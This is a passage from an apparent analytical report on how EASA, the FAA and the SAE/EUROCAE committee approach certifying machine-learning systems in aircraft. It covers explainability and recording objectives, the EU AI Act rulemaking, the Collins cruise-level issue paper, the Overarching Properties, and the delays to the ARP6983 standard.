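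How much the other building blocks require of applicants depends on the AI Level and the assurance level. AI assurance includes learning assurance, explanations for engineers, and data recording. Human factors covers explanations for pilots and the division of work between pilot and system. Safety risk mitigation uses measures such as monitors and backups to address the risk that remains because nobody can fully understand the network.

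### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA wants explanations for two audiences. One is the engineers, certification staff and accident investigators who need to know how inputs lead to outputs, and whether the network has picked up a bias or an unintended behaviour. Under objectives EXP-01 to EXP-03, the applicant lists these people, works out what they need and chooses methods to provide it. EASA refers applicants to CoDANN II for methods and expects research to produce better ones.

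Four more objectives concern the system in flight. It must indicate the level of confidence in its output (EXP-04) and check that its inputs are within the operational design domain (EXP-05). It must also check that its outputs stay within the specified performance (EXP-06) and that the confidence level is high enough (EXP-07). EXP-04 is the weak point because EASA sets no standard for how accurate the confidence indication must be. Daedalean's runway extractor indicated its confidence level, but the level was often far too high on unfamiliar runways.

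Pilots need no special explanations at AI Level 1A, because the system hardly changes how they work. From 1B upwards they do, since they have to judge advice. Suppose an assistant recommends diverting to an airport 80 miles away when another is only 50 miles away. Going by EASA's suggestions for objective EXP-12, a useful explanation could include:

- the goal, such as landing with the most fuel in reserve;
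- the circumstances the system considered, such as a closed runway at the nearer airport;
- any trade-off between safety, operations and cost;
- the source of the data, such as which weather report it used.

The amount of detail in an explanation should depend on the situation (EXP-13). A pilot handling a fire warning has no time to read four reasons, while one in quiet cruise may want all of them and should be able to ask for more (EXP-16). The timing should also depend on the situation (EXP-15). If a system can lower the landing gear by itself, the crew should know before it does so, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies. In other emergencies, the explanation may have to wait until afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as a form of explanation, which it calls "latent explainability".

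The hardest requirement, EXP-17, is that the applicant ensure each explanation is valid. EASA suggests no means of compliance. For example, a network might favour a distant airport because of a quirk in its training data, while the software that writes the explanation gives a closed runway at a nearer airport as the reason. A pilot may be more willing to accept bad advice if it comes with a plausible reason, so an invalid explanation could be worse than none.

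### Pilots and systems as a team

Cockpit designers already have to follow a European specification, CS 25.1302, which aims to prevent crew errors and help crews recover from the ones they make. EASA considers this specification a sound starting point for AI Level 1. Air traffic control has no equivalent. The EU regulation there covers topics such as fatigue and stress, but doesn't require designers to consider human factors when developing equipment.

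EASA wrote new objectives for AI Level 2. The system must build a "situation representation" (HF-01), a term EASA chose to avoid implying that a machine is aware of anything. It must share that representation with the pilot and change it when the pilot asks (HF-03). Where procedures require a second person to check a decision, the system must request that check from the pilot (HF-04).

Nobody has much experience with human-AI teams, and EASA writes that their complexity is at a level "we are not able to fully comprehend as of today". The objectives for Level 2B are therefore closer to a description of a good co-pilot than to requirements a test engineer could mark as pass or fail.

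### What the system has to record

Under objective EXP-09, the applicant must provide a way to record what the system did. Airlines need the data to monitor how crews use the system, and the developer needs it to check whether conditions in service have drifted from those assumed in training. Accident investigators need to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see where communication between pilot and system broke down. That may require recording voices or images of the pilot's workstation. For investigations, an airborne system also needs a memory that survives a crash.

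ACAS Xu's inputs are easy to store because they are only five numbers. Daedalean's landing system took six 12-megapixel images per second. At three bytes per pixel, that is 216 megabytes per second, or nearly 780 gigabytes per hour before compression. Storing only the 128 × 128 cut-outs passed to the second network would take about one gigabyte per hour. But if the first network had selected a river instead of a runway, investigators would not be able to see the runway it missed.

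### The ethics assessment

The European Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines in 2019 and a checklist in 2020. EASA adapted them into eight objectives, some of which matter directly for safety. Under ET-08, the applicant assesses whether pilots will lose skills that the system makes less necessary, and plans training to preserve them. ET-07 covers the new skills pilots will need.

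Under ET-02, the system must not create overreliance or emotional attachment, or manipulate its user. EASA accepts reliance as long as the pilot can still oversee the system, and wants tests to confirm this before approval. I doubt such tests can be conclusive, because people tend to stop checking a system only after it has worked well for months.

Other objectives are further from usual certification work. Applicants must comply with data protection law (ET-03), avoid unfair bias that could harm safety (ET-04), and tell users they are dealing with AI (ET-05). ET-06 requires an environmental analysis, including the system's lifetime energy use and whether the system could lead to more air traffic. EASA leaves some wider questions about jobs and society to other authorities.

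These objectives also help EASA align its guidance with EU law. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, link them to the EU AI Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. The slides also show overreliance moving from ethics to human factors, where it fits better.

### What EASA refuses for now

In Issue 02, EASA sets these limits:

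- The network must be frozen at approval and may not learn in service.
- A machine-learning constituent may not contain items at assurance level A or B. Air traffic systems have a corresponding limit on their own scale.
- Networks trained without labelled examples may only be used at assurance level D.
- Applicants may not claim a lower assurance level for an item inside the constituent because of how they designed the system around it.

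EASA excludes networks that keep learning because approval applies to a particular design, and continued learning soon changes that design. In the roadmap, it calls this incompatible with current certification processes. It says it caps assurance levels because there is little operating experience with the guidance and some of the hardest objectives for critical systems still have no accepted means of compliance. It promises to review the ban on reducing assurance levels as experience grows.

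The cap makes sense as a first step. Service at assurance level C can show whether learning assurance finds the errors it should, but it can't measure the reliability that level A demands. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would need less than four months to complete the 300,000 failure-free hours that support a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours, the limit for major failures. The same fleet would need 3,000 years to complete the three billion hours for a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

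EASA lets developers raise a network's assurance level in small steps. To move a network approved at level D up to level C, for example, a developer can reuse the existing records and add what is missing, by reverse engineering if necessary.

### How projects go ahead without rules

Companies can apply for approval without waiting for new regulations. In 2023, EASA reported that it was already applying the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, and that it had received the first applications with limited use of machine learning. In these projects, a certification review item can refer to the concept paper's objectives.

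The guidance is optional, but its objectives become mandatory for an applicant once EASA includes them in the project's agreed terms. EASA states in both issues that following the guidance does not guarantee approval.

In September 2026, EASA proposed a test for AI tools that help people design or maintain aircraft but are not used in flight. A tool may not need qualification, the approval process for tools, if someone independently checks everything it produces. Otherwise, the amount of qualification it needs depends on the risk. For example, if a program marks dents in photographs of an aircraft, a missed dent does little harm when a mechanic still inspects the whole surface, but safety depends on the program when the mechanic looks only at the marked places.

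### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. These apply to aircraft makers only indirectly, through detailed rules made under Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law, which Article 108 amends for this purpose. When the Act was still a proposal, EASA expected this change to affect rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones.

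The terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts: a general framework that responds to the Act, means of compliance and guidance for that framework, changes to the rules for the fields named in Article 108, and changes for other fields such as aerodromes. EASA lists seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks it intends to amend but plans only a "light" impact assessment, which seems thin for a project of this size.

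The first product was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it covers assistance and human-AI teaming (AI Levels 1 and 2). According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal would require a risk assessment of ordinary failures and AI-specific hazards before anyone seeks authorisation to use an AI system. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep traceable records. EASA told Halldale that the initial cap on criticality and the ban on learning in service remain.

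In the roadmap, EASA planned a "Part-AI", a new part of EU aviation law with requirements for authorities, organisations and AI systems. According to EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, the NPA instead contains "detailed specifications" with means of compliance and guidance. EASA issues such documents by its own decision. A second proposal is supposed to link the specifications to the existing regulations for each field. Until it does, the rules for aircraft design will not include them.

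Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. The second proposal had not appeared by September, when Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) was published. The consultation on the first proposal, originally three months long, had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments.

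### What pilots objected to

In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, says humans should remain the only decision-makers and warns against any rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. That position conflicts with the definition of AI Level 2B, in which the pilot has only partial authority. The unions have an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, but their concern is reasonable because EASA admits that it understands little about human-AI teams.

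The ECA also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions, and wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. Taken literally, this would rule out most deep networks, because the existing software standards rely on requirements and code that a reviewer can read. EASA accepts that some of a network's behaviour will remain unexplained, and asks the applicant to limit the consequences. The two positions are hard to reconcile except for systems whose advice a pilot can easily check.

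A third complaint, from the ECA, is about data. It opposes punitive or commercial use of data from pilots, and wants collective consent and compensation. EASA's recording objectives make this a practical problem, because the recordings investigators need to identify a failing network also capture what the crew said and did. Pilots who fear punishment may resist being recorded.

### Forecasts and events

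EASA has been slower than it expected, mostly with AI Level 3. In December 2021, it planned to publish guidance on AI Levels 2 and 3 within three years. In the 2023 roadmap, it promised a draft for AI Level 3 in 2025, and in March 2024 it gave itself two more years. The draft came out in June 2026. The guidance for AI Level 2 was closer to schedule, with a draft in February 2023 and the final version in March 2024. EASA planned to complete the guidance for AI Levels 1 and 2 in 2026, but it must first address the comments on the NPA.

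The approval dates in the roadmaps are mostly what manufacturers expected. Lopez asked in the article's title whether certification by 2025 was "utopia or reality". In 2023, EASA still gave 2025 as the date for the first approvals at AI Level 1, and thought they might come sooner. In September 2026, however, EASA described AI assistance for aircrew as "being explored". Manufacturers expected approvals at AI Levels 2 and 3A (for single-pilot airliners, for example) around 2035, and fully autonomous airliners after 2050. EASA stresses that the 2035 date is a prediction, not a target.

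### Should general requirements come first?

EASA's main argument for starting with general requirements is that the problems are largely the same in every field. A network that finds dents and one that transcribes a controller's speech both need representative data and a defined set of operating conditions. Writing these requirements once is easier than negotiating them separately for seventeen sets of rules, and the AI Act calls for general requirements anyway.

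Early guidance also saves applicants money. Without it, a company might photograph 14 airports and learn only at the end that it needed a separate test set from other runways. Start-ups with no background in aviation benefit most, since they are the least likely to guess what a regulator will want.

EASA risks turning guesses into requirements. It concedes in Issue 02 that current technology may not yet meet some of the objectives. One example is LM-04, on generalisation bounds. EASA published Issue 02 two months before the MLEAP contract ended, and the project then found such bounds inconclusive for deep networks. Yet the terms of reference for RMT.0742 name Issue 02 as the basis for the new rules. The FAA avoids this risk by starting with single applications, but this gives later applicants less guidance.

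I think EASA has the stronger case for AI Level 1. The objectives on data, operating conditions and recording come from work on real systems, and the cap on assurance levels limits the harm if some of those objectives turn out to be wrong. The case is much weaker for AI Level 2B, where the requirements describe a kind of teamwork that no airline crew has yet tried. EASA could leave that part as a concept paper until someone has flown such a system. Applicants would lose little, since manufacturers do not expect approvals before about 2035.

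## Why did the FAA start from single applications?

The FAA has approached AI certification in the opposite order from EASA. In early 2023 its chief scientist for AI, Trung Pham, described to an advisory committee a "bottom-up methodology" in which the agency would first work with specific applications, then generalise what it had learned to a broad range of AI systems. In *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA*, Pham (2023) was answering a complaint from industry that the agency had no published plan.

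### What companies asked for

In 2022, the Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee recommended that the FAA publish a roadmap for AI. Its subcommittee on aircraft safety repeated the request because companies were reluctant to put machine learning into new products without knowing how to certify it. The subcommittee asked when the FAA would issue guidance for systems of different criticality, different kinds of training data, and updates to networks already in service. It also said that other regulators' roadmaps were vague and not useful to industry. It didn't name those regulators, but EASA had published its roadmap in 2020.

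Pham had joined in June 2022 and planned to publish by October 2023. In the same slides, Pham joked about the advantage of being late by pairing pioneers with the successors that overtook them, such as BlackBerry with the iPhone, and then EASA's roadmap with the FAA's. There was some truth in this, since the FAA could read EASA's objectives and industry's reactions before writing anything. In *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pham (2024) credits EASA's pioneering work with informing the American document. The Air Current, an aviation news service, was more critical, writing that the FAA had long since ceded leadership on AI to EASA.

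The FAA held technical exchange meetings with companies in 2023 and 2024, and released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The 31-page document mostly concerns systems used in flight.

### The seven principles

| Principle | What it allows or requires | What it excludes or postpones |
|---|---|---|
| Work within the aviation ecosystem | Existing rules, with new methods only where the old ones fail | A separate rulebook for AI |
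| Focus on safety | Checks for bias that could make a system unsafe | Wider effects on society |
| Avoid personification | Automation that controls particular functions | Treating a system as a crew member |
| Separate "learned" from "learning" AI | Frozen networks, with fresh assurance for each version | Networks that change in service, for now |
| Take an incremental approach | Methods agreed project by project | One list of evidence for every kind of AI |
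| Use the safety continuum | Early use in experimental aircraft, small drones and minor functions | Starting with critical functions on airliners |
| Use industry standards | Methods that companies and authorities write together | Automatic acceptance of standards that don't suit aviation |

The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". This is consistent with the first principle if one separates the regulations from the guidance beneath them. A regulation like section 25.1309 applies however engineers built the equipment, so the FAA expects it to be adequate for frozen networks. The guidance on tracing requirements into code fails for these networks.

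The second principle follows from the limits of the FAA's legal authority. A system that monitors pilots' health has to work for every ethnic group, because otherwise it would be unsafe for some crews. The American roadmap has no counterpart to the environmental analysis that EASA wants.

The FAA warns against personifying AI mainly because talk of an AI that makes decisions can hide who is responsible. When software takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task shifts to the company that designed the software. The FAA also worries that a pilot who thinks of a system as a colleague may expect it to make the mistakes a human would. In Florida, Daedalean's prototype briefly tracked a river with two bridges as though it were a runway, which no human co-pilot would do.

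In the FAA's terms, AI can therefore perform autopilot functions but cannot be a co-pilot. An applicant with a virtual co-pilot, EASA's example for AI Level 2B, might have to describe it to EASA as a team member and to the FAA as automation. The FAA would also treat most questions about how the pilot works with the product as ordinary human factors questions, unless AI added a risk that other automation does not have.

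The distinction between learned and learning systems has the most practical effect. Developers finish training a learned system before it enters service, so engineers can examine the version that will fly. A learning system keeps changing in operation, so its developer would have to show that the learning stays safe. The FAA calls this a low-priority research topic and suggests that such systems might need new regulations, perhaps with repeated certification. For now, the result is much the same as EASA's ban.

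Many companies will want something in between, where they collect data in service, retrain the network every few months and install the new version. The FAA classes these networks as learned systems and requires assurance for each version. It says the effort should be proportionate but gives no method, though the subcommittee had asked for one. At a 2025 panel discussion, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi developer Joby Aviation called safe updating "the next big question" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

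### The policy that has not appeared

Under the roadmap's timetable, the FAA planned to draft two documents by the end of 2024. A policy statement would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and a memo would list points to discuss with them. Position papers generalising from several projects were due in early 2026. Advisory circulars, the FAA's usual form of general guidance, had no date. According to RTCA's *Webinar Taps FAA Chief Scientist for Perspective on Assuring Safety of AI/ML* (2024), Pham also promised a technical concept paper "in the near future".

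The FAA does not seem to have published the policy statement. On 28 September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject. This is weak evidence alone, because a comment period could have opened and closed earlier. But Paul and colleagues, writing for the FAA in July 2026, still relied on the 2024 roadmap for the agency's position on AI.

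The FAA has since issued other documents. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sets out principles and terms for automation in general and ties them to existing policies on aircraft certification and pilot ratings. Its *Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) governs agency employees' use of chatbots and similar tools. The agency has also published research reports, but these are not policy. A company that wants to certify a neural network still has to negotiate an issue paper.

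### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace trained a compact neural network for a function called Recommended Cruise Level. Airliners generally burn less fuel at higher altitudes, up to a limit that depends on their weight, though the wind may favour a lower altitude. The best altitude also rises as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. The network is meant to replace a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computing. Kirov (2026), in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, names lower demand on avionics computers as one reason for using machine learning on aircraft.

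Pilots gained nothing new from this. In the panel discussion Evans reported on, Kyle Ford of Collins said the goal was to test the certification path and that the company had worked directly with the FAA for over a year.

Collins deliberately chose a function that could do little harm. The network only makes a suggestion and the pilot decides, so the function needed assurance level D. That spared Collins from having to provide low-level requirements and structural coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what the company submitted in its opening white paper:

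- the design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training tools and settings;
- test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how these kinds of evidence could show compliance with the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several TSOs, so Collins can use the same method for more than one type of equipment.

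An approved issue paper settles the method but does not approve a product. Neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues, who presented their paper in September 2025, reported that Collins had since obtained TSO or installation approval for equipment containing the network. One of the paper's three authors works for Collins, so the public account of what the FAA accepted comes largely from the applicant.

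### What the FAA wants to measure

The FAA did bring some general ideas to such negotiations. In its exchange meetings with industry, it described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to set requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The definitions below come from Bezzecchi and colleagues, while the examples are invented and involve a network that recommends altitudes.

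| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the development data | Within 100 feet of the original algorithm |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | No recommendation if the aircraft's weight is out of range |
| Expected error | Statistical error on new inputs | Average error below 150 feet |
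| Confidence | Statistical measure of how good the output is | 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of errors exceed 500 feet |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes slightly | 1% more weight moves the answer by at most 200 feet |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Examples for every combination of weight, wind and temperature bands |

Even for this easy function, an applicant might do better to set the error limit in kilograms of wasted fuel than in feet. Suppose the software rounds the network's output to the nearest thousand feet. An output of 35,490 feet becomes 35,000 and one of 35,510 becomes 36,000, so a 20-foot error can change the recommendation by 1,000 feet. Yet the aircraft would probably use almost the same amount of fuel at either altitude.

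The list also shows how the FAA differs from EASA. The FAA wants evidence about the finished network and worries that the draft industry standard puts too much weight on the development process. EASA's learning assurance also includes tests of the finished network, but much of it concerns how the developer managed the data and training. The FAA's emphasis seems right for a cruise-altitude adviser, because engineers can compare the network with the old algorithm. It is less promising for critical functions, whose required failure rates are too low to measure.

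### Three properties in place of a checklist

For networks that existing methods cannot handle, the FAA has been exploring an alternative with NASA and industry. An applicant would not have to complete prescribed steps like those in DO-178C. It would argue, with evidence, that its product has three Overarching Properties. Paul and colleagues take the definitions from NASA's Michael Holloway, who had earlier helped reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C. The landing-gear warning from the start of this report, which should sound below 500 feet with the gear up, can illustrate all three:

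- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people actually want. If crews need the warning at 800 feet, a program that faithfully uses 500 lacks this property.
- **Correctness:** the product does what its definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions. The network whose training ended at 97 fails here, because it stays silent between 500 and 300 feet.
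- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact. The stray line that silenced the horn at low speeds violates this one.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network because a reviewer can't point to the part that nobody asked for, as they could with a stray line of code. Paul and colleagues first tried the approach on an assurance level D system, then on the hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after landing.

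The argument for intent depends on requirements that are correct, complete and verifiable, and on training data that suit the operating conditions. For correctness, engineers must qualify the network with data that were not used to develop it, and test it both after training and on its target computer. Conventional parts of the system can still follow DO-178C.

For innocuity, they now list every way the network's output could contribute to a hazard, instead of looking for unneeded parts of the network. Each hazard on the list needs a requirement that addresses it, either in the network's own software or in the system that receives its output. A wrong answer to an ordinary image also counts as a failure, even though some wrong answers are normal for any network. The network's software cannot detect such an error by itself, so the flight management system in their design compares the outputs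 of three networks.

The argument depends on the list being complete, which Paul and colleagues concede is hard to prove. One of their requirements is that the training data cover all *known* variations in the input. They also leave engineers to decide what evidence would support each step. The study therefore shows how an applicant could organise a case for a critical network, but it does not include a completed case.

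Daw and Holloway call it a misconception that the properties are too abstract to be practical. Holloway defined the properties, and the FAA helped pay for the work. The criticism still has some merit, because with a checklist a small company knows what to do next and the regulator knows when the company has finished. With three broad properties, both sides have to judge whether an argument is persuasive, and two certification offices could reach different answers.

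### Can one project teach the next?

The FAA starts from individual projects because AI systems differ so much that a single guideline on evidence might not work for all of them. Working from real products also keeps the requirements in proportion to the risk. Wes Ryan, who certified new technology at the FAA for 20 years before joining Northrop Grumman, told the 2025 panel that the agency wants industry to help teach the regulator. This approach has a clear advantage over writing objectives first, because companies that try to meet a requirement can tell the agency if it is impossible.

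But other companies may not find out what the FAA learns from each application. Issue papers often contain confidential design details, so the FAA seldom publishes them. Under the roadmap, the agency passes on the lessons partly through special conditions, which are public. Yet it writes a special condition only when existing regulations are inadequate, and it expects those regulations to be adequate for frozen networks. Most of what it learns could therefore remain unpublished until it releases the position papers.

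The lessons from easy cases may also be wrong for harder ones. The FAA names three common uses of AI: solving equations efficiently, recognising features in an image, and understanding the surroundings. Recommended Cruise Level belongs to the first. Collins could calculate the right answer for any input, which no developer of a runway detector can do. A company with a camera system could learn from Collins how to organise its evidence, but not how to show that its images represent the world's runways.

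*Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) applied the Overarching Properties to three learned systems and found some common ground, but the strategies for showing assurance differed with the technology and its use. The FAA will probably need several issue papers for each kind of application before it can generalise safely, which could take a long time at more than a year per project.

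### How the two agencies could agree

| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | General objectives | Agreements on single projects |
| Emphasis in the evidence | Control of data, training and implementation | Measured characteristics of the deployed network |
| Highest assurance level | C for now | No published limit, but low-risk uses first |
| Pilot and system | Human-AI teaming from AI Level 2 | Automation, with the designer responsible |
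| Ethics | Eight objectives | Only where safety is at stake |
| What later applicants can read | Concept papers and a proposed rule | The roadmap, and few project decisions |

Pham says the FAA's goal is mutual acceptance of design approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that both agencies will endorse a common industry standard. In the meantime, they suggest that the agencies use the existing US-EU aviation safety agreement to accept each other's findings on AI, and write special conditions or issue papers that suit both. The agencies could also review a few pilot projects together and publish more detailed papers on common uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues say companies should design their networks to satisfy whichever agency is stricter on each point.

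Publishing more would be the easiest of these, and would also help American applicants who cannot see what the FAA accepted from Collins. A joint review would be more informative if it covered something harder than cruising altitudes, such as a landing aid at assurance level C, because both agencies would have to decide whether the same images and test results were good enough. They have reason to do this soon. EASA is turning its objectives into formal specifications, and once those are binding, EASA will find it harder to accept an American approval that never addressed them.

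## What does the industry standard cover, and why has it taken so long?

A joint review would settle the case for one product. For later products, both agencies would rather refer applicants to a standard that companies and authorities have written together, as they do with DO-178C for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on one for machine learning since 2019. They share a single text, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published it.

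### Why regulators leave the details to industry

Aviation rules set goals but give little detail on engineering methods. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) shows how CS-25, the European certification specification for large aeroplanes, relies on industry standards such as ARP4754 and DO-178C for the details. An applicant who follows these standards does not have to defend its method from scratch.

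Shared standards also let one authority trust another's approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that mutual recognition has traditionally relied on documents that an international committee writes and each authority then adopts in its own guidance. Machine learning has no such document yet.

### Who writes it

SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 are writing the standard as a single group. By 2021 they had more than 500 engineers, including some from aircraft and equipment makers such as Airbus, Boeing, Thales and Safran, and others from the chip makers Nvidia and Intel. EASA, the FAA and NASA also took part. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists one chair from Airbus and one from Thales, the same two companies that supplied the co-chairs in 2021, according to *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021). The standard's editor is David Redman of AVSI, who also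 led the AFE 87 report.

Subgroups draft the chapters. SAE then holds a ballot, in which committee members vote and comment on the draft. EUROCAE holds an open consultation, in which non-members may also comment. After the group has dealt with the comments, EUROCAE's Council decides whether to publish. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 19 organisations on the Council, including EASA and eight makers of aircraft or equipment, but not the FAA.

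To reach consensus, such committees have to deal with any serious objection from a large company or an authority, and often the easiest way is to leave the disputed matter out. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the group could not agree on guidance for assurance levels A and B, so the first issue stops at C.

### A new layer between systems and software

The existing standards have one layer for systems and another below it for items, the individual pieces of software and hardware. A trained network fits neither layer well, because system engineers do not design weights and programmers cannot trace a weight to a requirement. The draft therefore adds a layer in between for the machine-learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides based on the seventh draft, defines this constituent much as EASA does.

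Constituents come in two categories:

- **Category 1** contains whole items. If Daedalean's traffic detector ran its network on an FPGA and prepared the images on an ordinary processor, the constituent would contain a hardware item and a software item.
- **Category 2** is part of a single item. The Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes seems to fit here, since it is a component of a larger program.

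*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) followed an interim version of the draft. Together with the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues, it suggests this sequence:

1. System engineers write the system's requirements and operating conditions.
2. Machine-learning engineers derive requirements and an operational design domain for the constituent.
3. They specify the data and collect them.
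4. They train a model and verify it against the constituent's requirements.
5. They write a description of the finished model for each item that will run some of it.
6. Programmers and hardware engineers implement those descriptions under DO-178C and DO-254.
7. The team assembles the items and checks that the network still performs as it did after training.

Step 5 makes the old standards usable again. A programmer can trace a line of code to a description that specifies multiplying given inputs by given weights, adding the products and replacing any negative sum with zero, and a reviewer can compare the two. The evidence that the weights are the right ones comes from data and test results at the constituent level.

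Step 7 is necessary because items that pass their separate checks can still cause errors when combined. Suppose a developer splits a network between two chips, and each chip rounds its results by no more than its description allows. Both chips pass, but their combined rounding errors could still change a detection.

The committee's slides are less convincing on two points. They describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That description fits the code in step 6, but a network can meet all its requirements and still misread some images. The slides also treat graphics processors as "random hardware", which presumably means parts that fail at random. Daedalean's trouble with these chips was undocumented built-in code, which a failure rate would not reveal.

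### How much the draft requires

As under DO-178C, the severity of a failure determines which objectives apply and what records the developer must keep. The number of objectives was still changing in August 2025.

*Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared an early list of the objectives with seven other guidelines, including EASA's concept paper and the AFE 87 report. Only three of the seven covered more than half of the list. This shows that the draft was detailed, but not that it was better than the others, because the paper judged them against the committee's own list.

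The standard should make the most difference at assurance level C, the level Daedalean's landing aid would need if a pilot were watching the runway. At level D, developers can already proceed without it. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) proposed a method that needs no new regulations, and Collins later agreed on a method with the FAA for its altitude adviser.

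Some small-aircraft makers may eventually be able to use a software standard for lower-risk uses that a separate EUROCAE group, WG-127, is writing. Its members think some level C software should be treated as falling between levels C and D. The group also wants the standard to cover AI, and planned to release a draft for comment in 2026.

### What the first issue leaves out

The first issue of the standard covers frozen models trained on labelled examples, in aircraft with or without crew and in air traffic systems. These limits largely match EASA's. The standard does not cover information security or human factors, both of which EASA's concept papers address. A company with a landing aid could therefore use the standard to justify its network, but would need other guidance on how pilots should use the aid.

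The committee plans to deal with some of the gaps in separate reports. On 27 October 2026, EUROCAE's page gave these dates:

| Planned report | Target |
|---|---|
| Assessment of human factors concerns | End of 2026 |
| Assessment of information security concerns | End of 2026 |
| Supporting information for the standard | Mid-2027 |
| Reinforcement learning: considerations and gap analysis | Mid-2027 |
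| Use cases | Mid-2027 |

Judging by their titles, the reports on human factors, security and reinforcement learning will describe problems, leaving any requirements for later. The committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard, which has no published date. EASA is ahead of industry in this area, having already included the technique in its proposed Issue 03.

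The delay to the use cases may matter more. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish them by mid-2026, at about the same time as the standard, but they are now due after it. An objective such as "the data must be representative" gives little guidance without an example of what data was accepted for a particular camera and runway. EASA has also told the committee that it will recognise the standard only if it reflects several use cases and experience from real projects.

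Retraining is another possible gap. In 2021 the committee had a subgroup on changes to previously developed machine-learning systems, but EUROCAE's latest annual report does not list one. Another subgroup may have taken over the work.

Apart from the Statement of Concerns, the committee has published one document, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024). This 25-page taxonomy classifies AI techniques and deliberately contains no guidance or objectives. Agreeing on terms takes work because the two professions can use the same word differently. To an aviation engineer, validation means checking that the requirements are right, while a machine-learning engineer uses validation data to choose between candidate networks.

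### The missed dates

The committee was late from the start. EUROCAE set up its group in June 2019 and wanted the first report within six months, but the Statement of Concerns did not come out until April 2021. The standard itself has slipped much further:

| When the forecast was current | Expected publication |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Mid-2023 |
| June 2024 | Second quarter of 2025 |
| August 2025 | June 2026 |
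| June 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| October 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

The June 2024 forecast was for a "first public version", which could have meant a draft. If so, it was off by only a few months, since EUROCAE opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025. The latest date may also be less exact than it looks. EUROCAE's page gives 31 December as the publication date of both the taxonomy and the Statement of Concerns, although SAE issued them on 12 December and 30 April, so EUROCAE may be using 31 December just to mean "this year".

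The standard's designation changed during drafting. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) cites a February 2023 draft as AS6983, where AS stands for Aerospace Standard. By June 2024 it had become ARP6983, for Aerospace Recommended Practice. The title also changed, from a "process standard" for products implementing AI to "guidelines" for systems implemented with machine learning. The new wording is more modest and fits the narrower scope. The change probably makes little difference to applicants, because regulators accept ARP4754, which is also a recommended practice.

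The first SAE ballot closed on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee had to settle nearly 40 comments a week to hold a second ballot in March 2026 as planned. EUROCAE's consultation, which closed in mid-September, added many more comments.

Others are already using the draft standard. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) builds on its approach to data, and *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a compiler for neural-network hardware designed in anticipation of the standard. EASA cited the draft in its first rulemaking proposal in November 2025. Like anyone else who relies on the draft, the agency may have to redo some work when the final text appears.

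### Why it has taken so long

People involved in the work have given several reasons for the delay. In 2021, committee members already called the mid-2023 target very ambitious, because the standard had to serve both aircraft and ground systems and the technology was new to industry or still a research topic. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* warned in 2022 that a formal consensus process could take many years, as it had for DO-178C and ARP4754A. EUROCAE mentions intensive work on the comments since the consultation and reports "strong alignment" on the technical content, but does not say why the date moved again.

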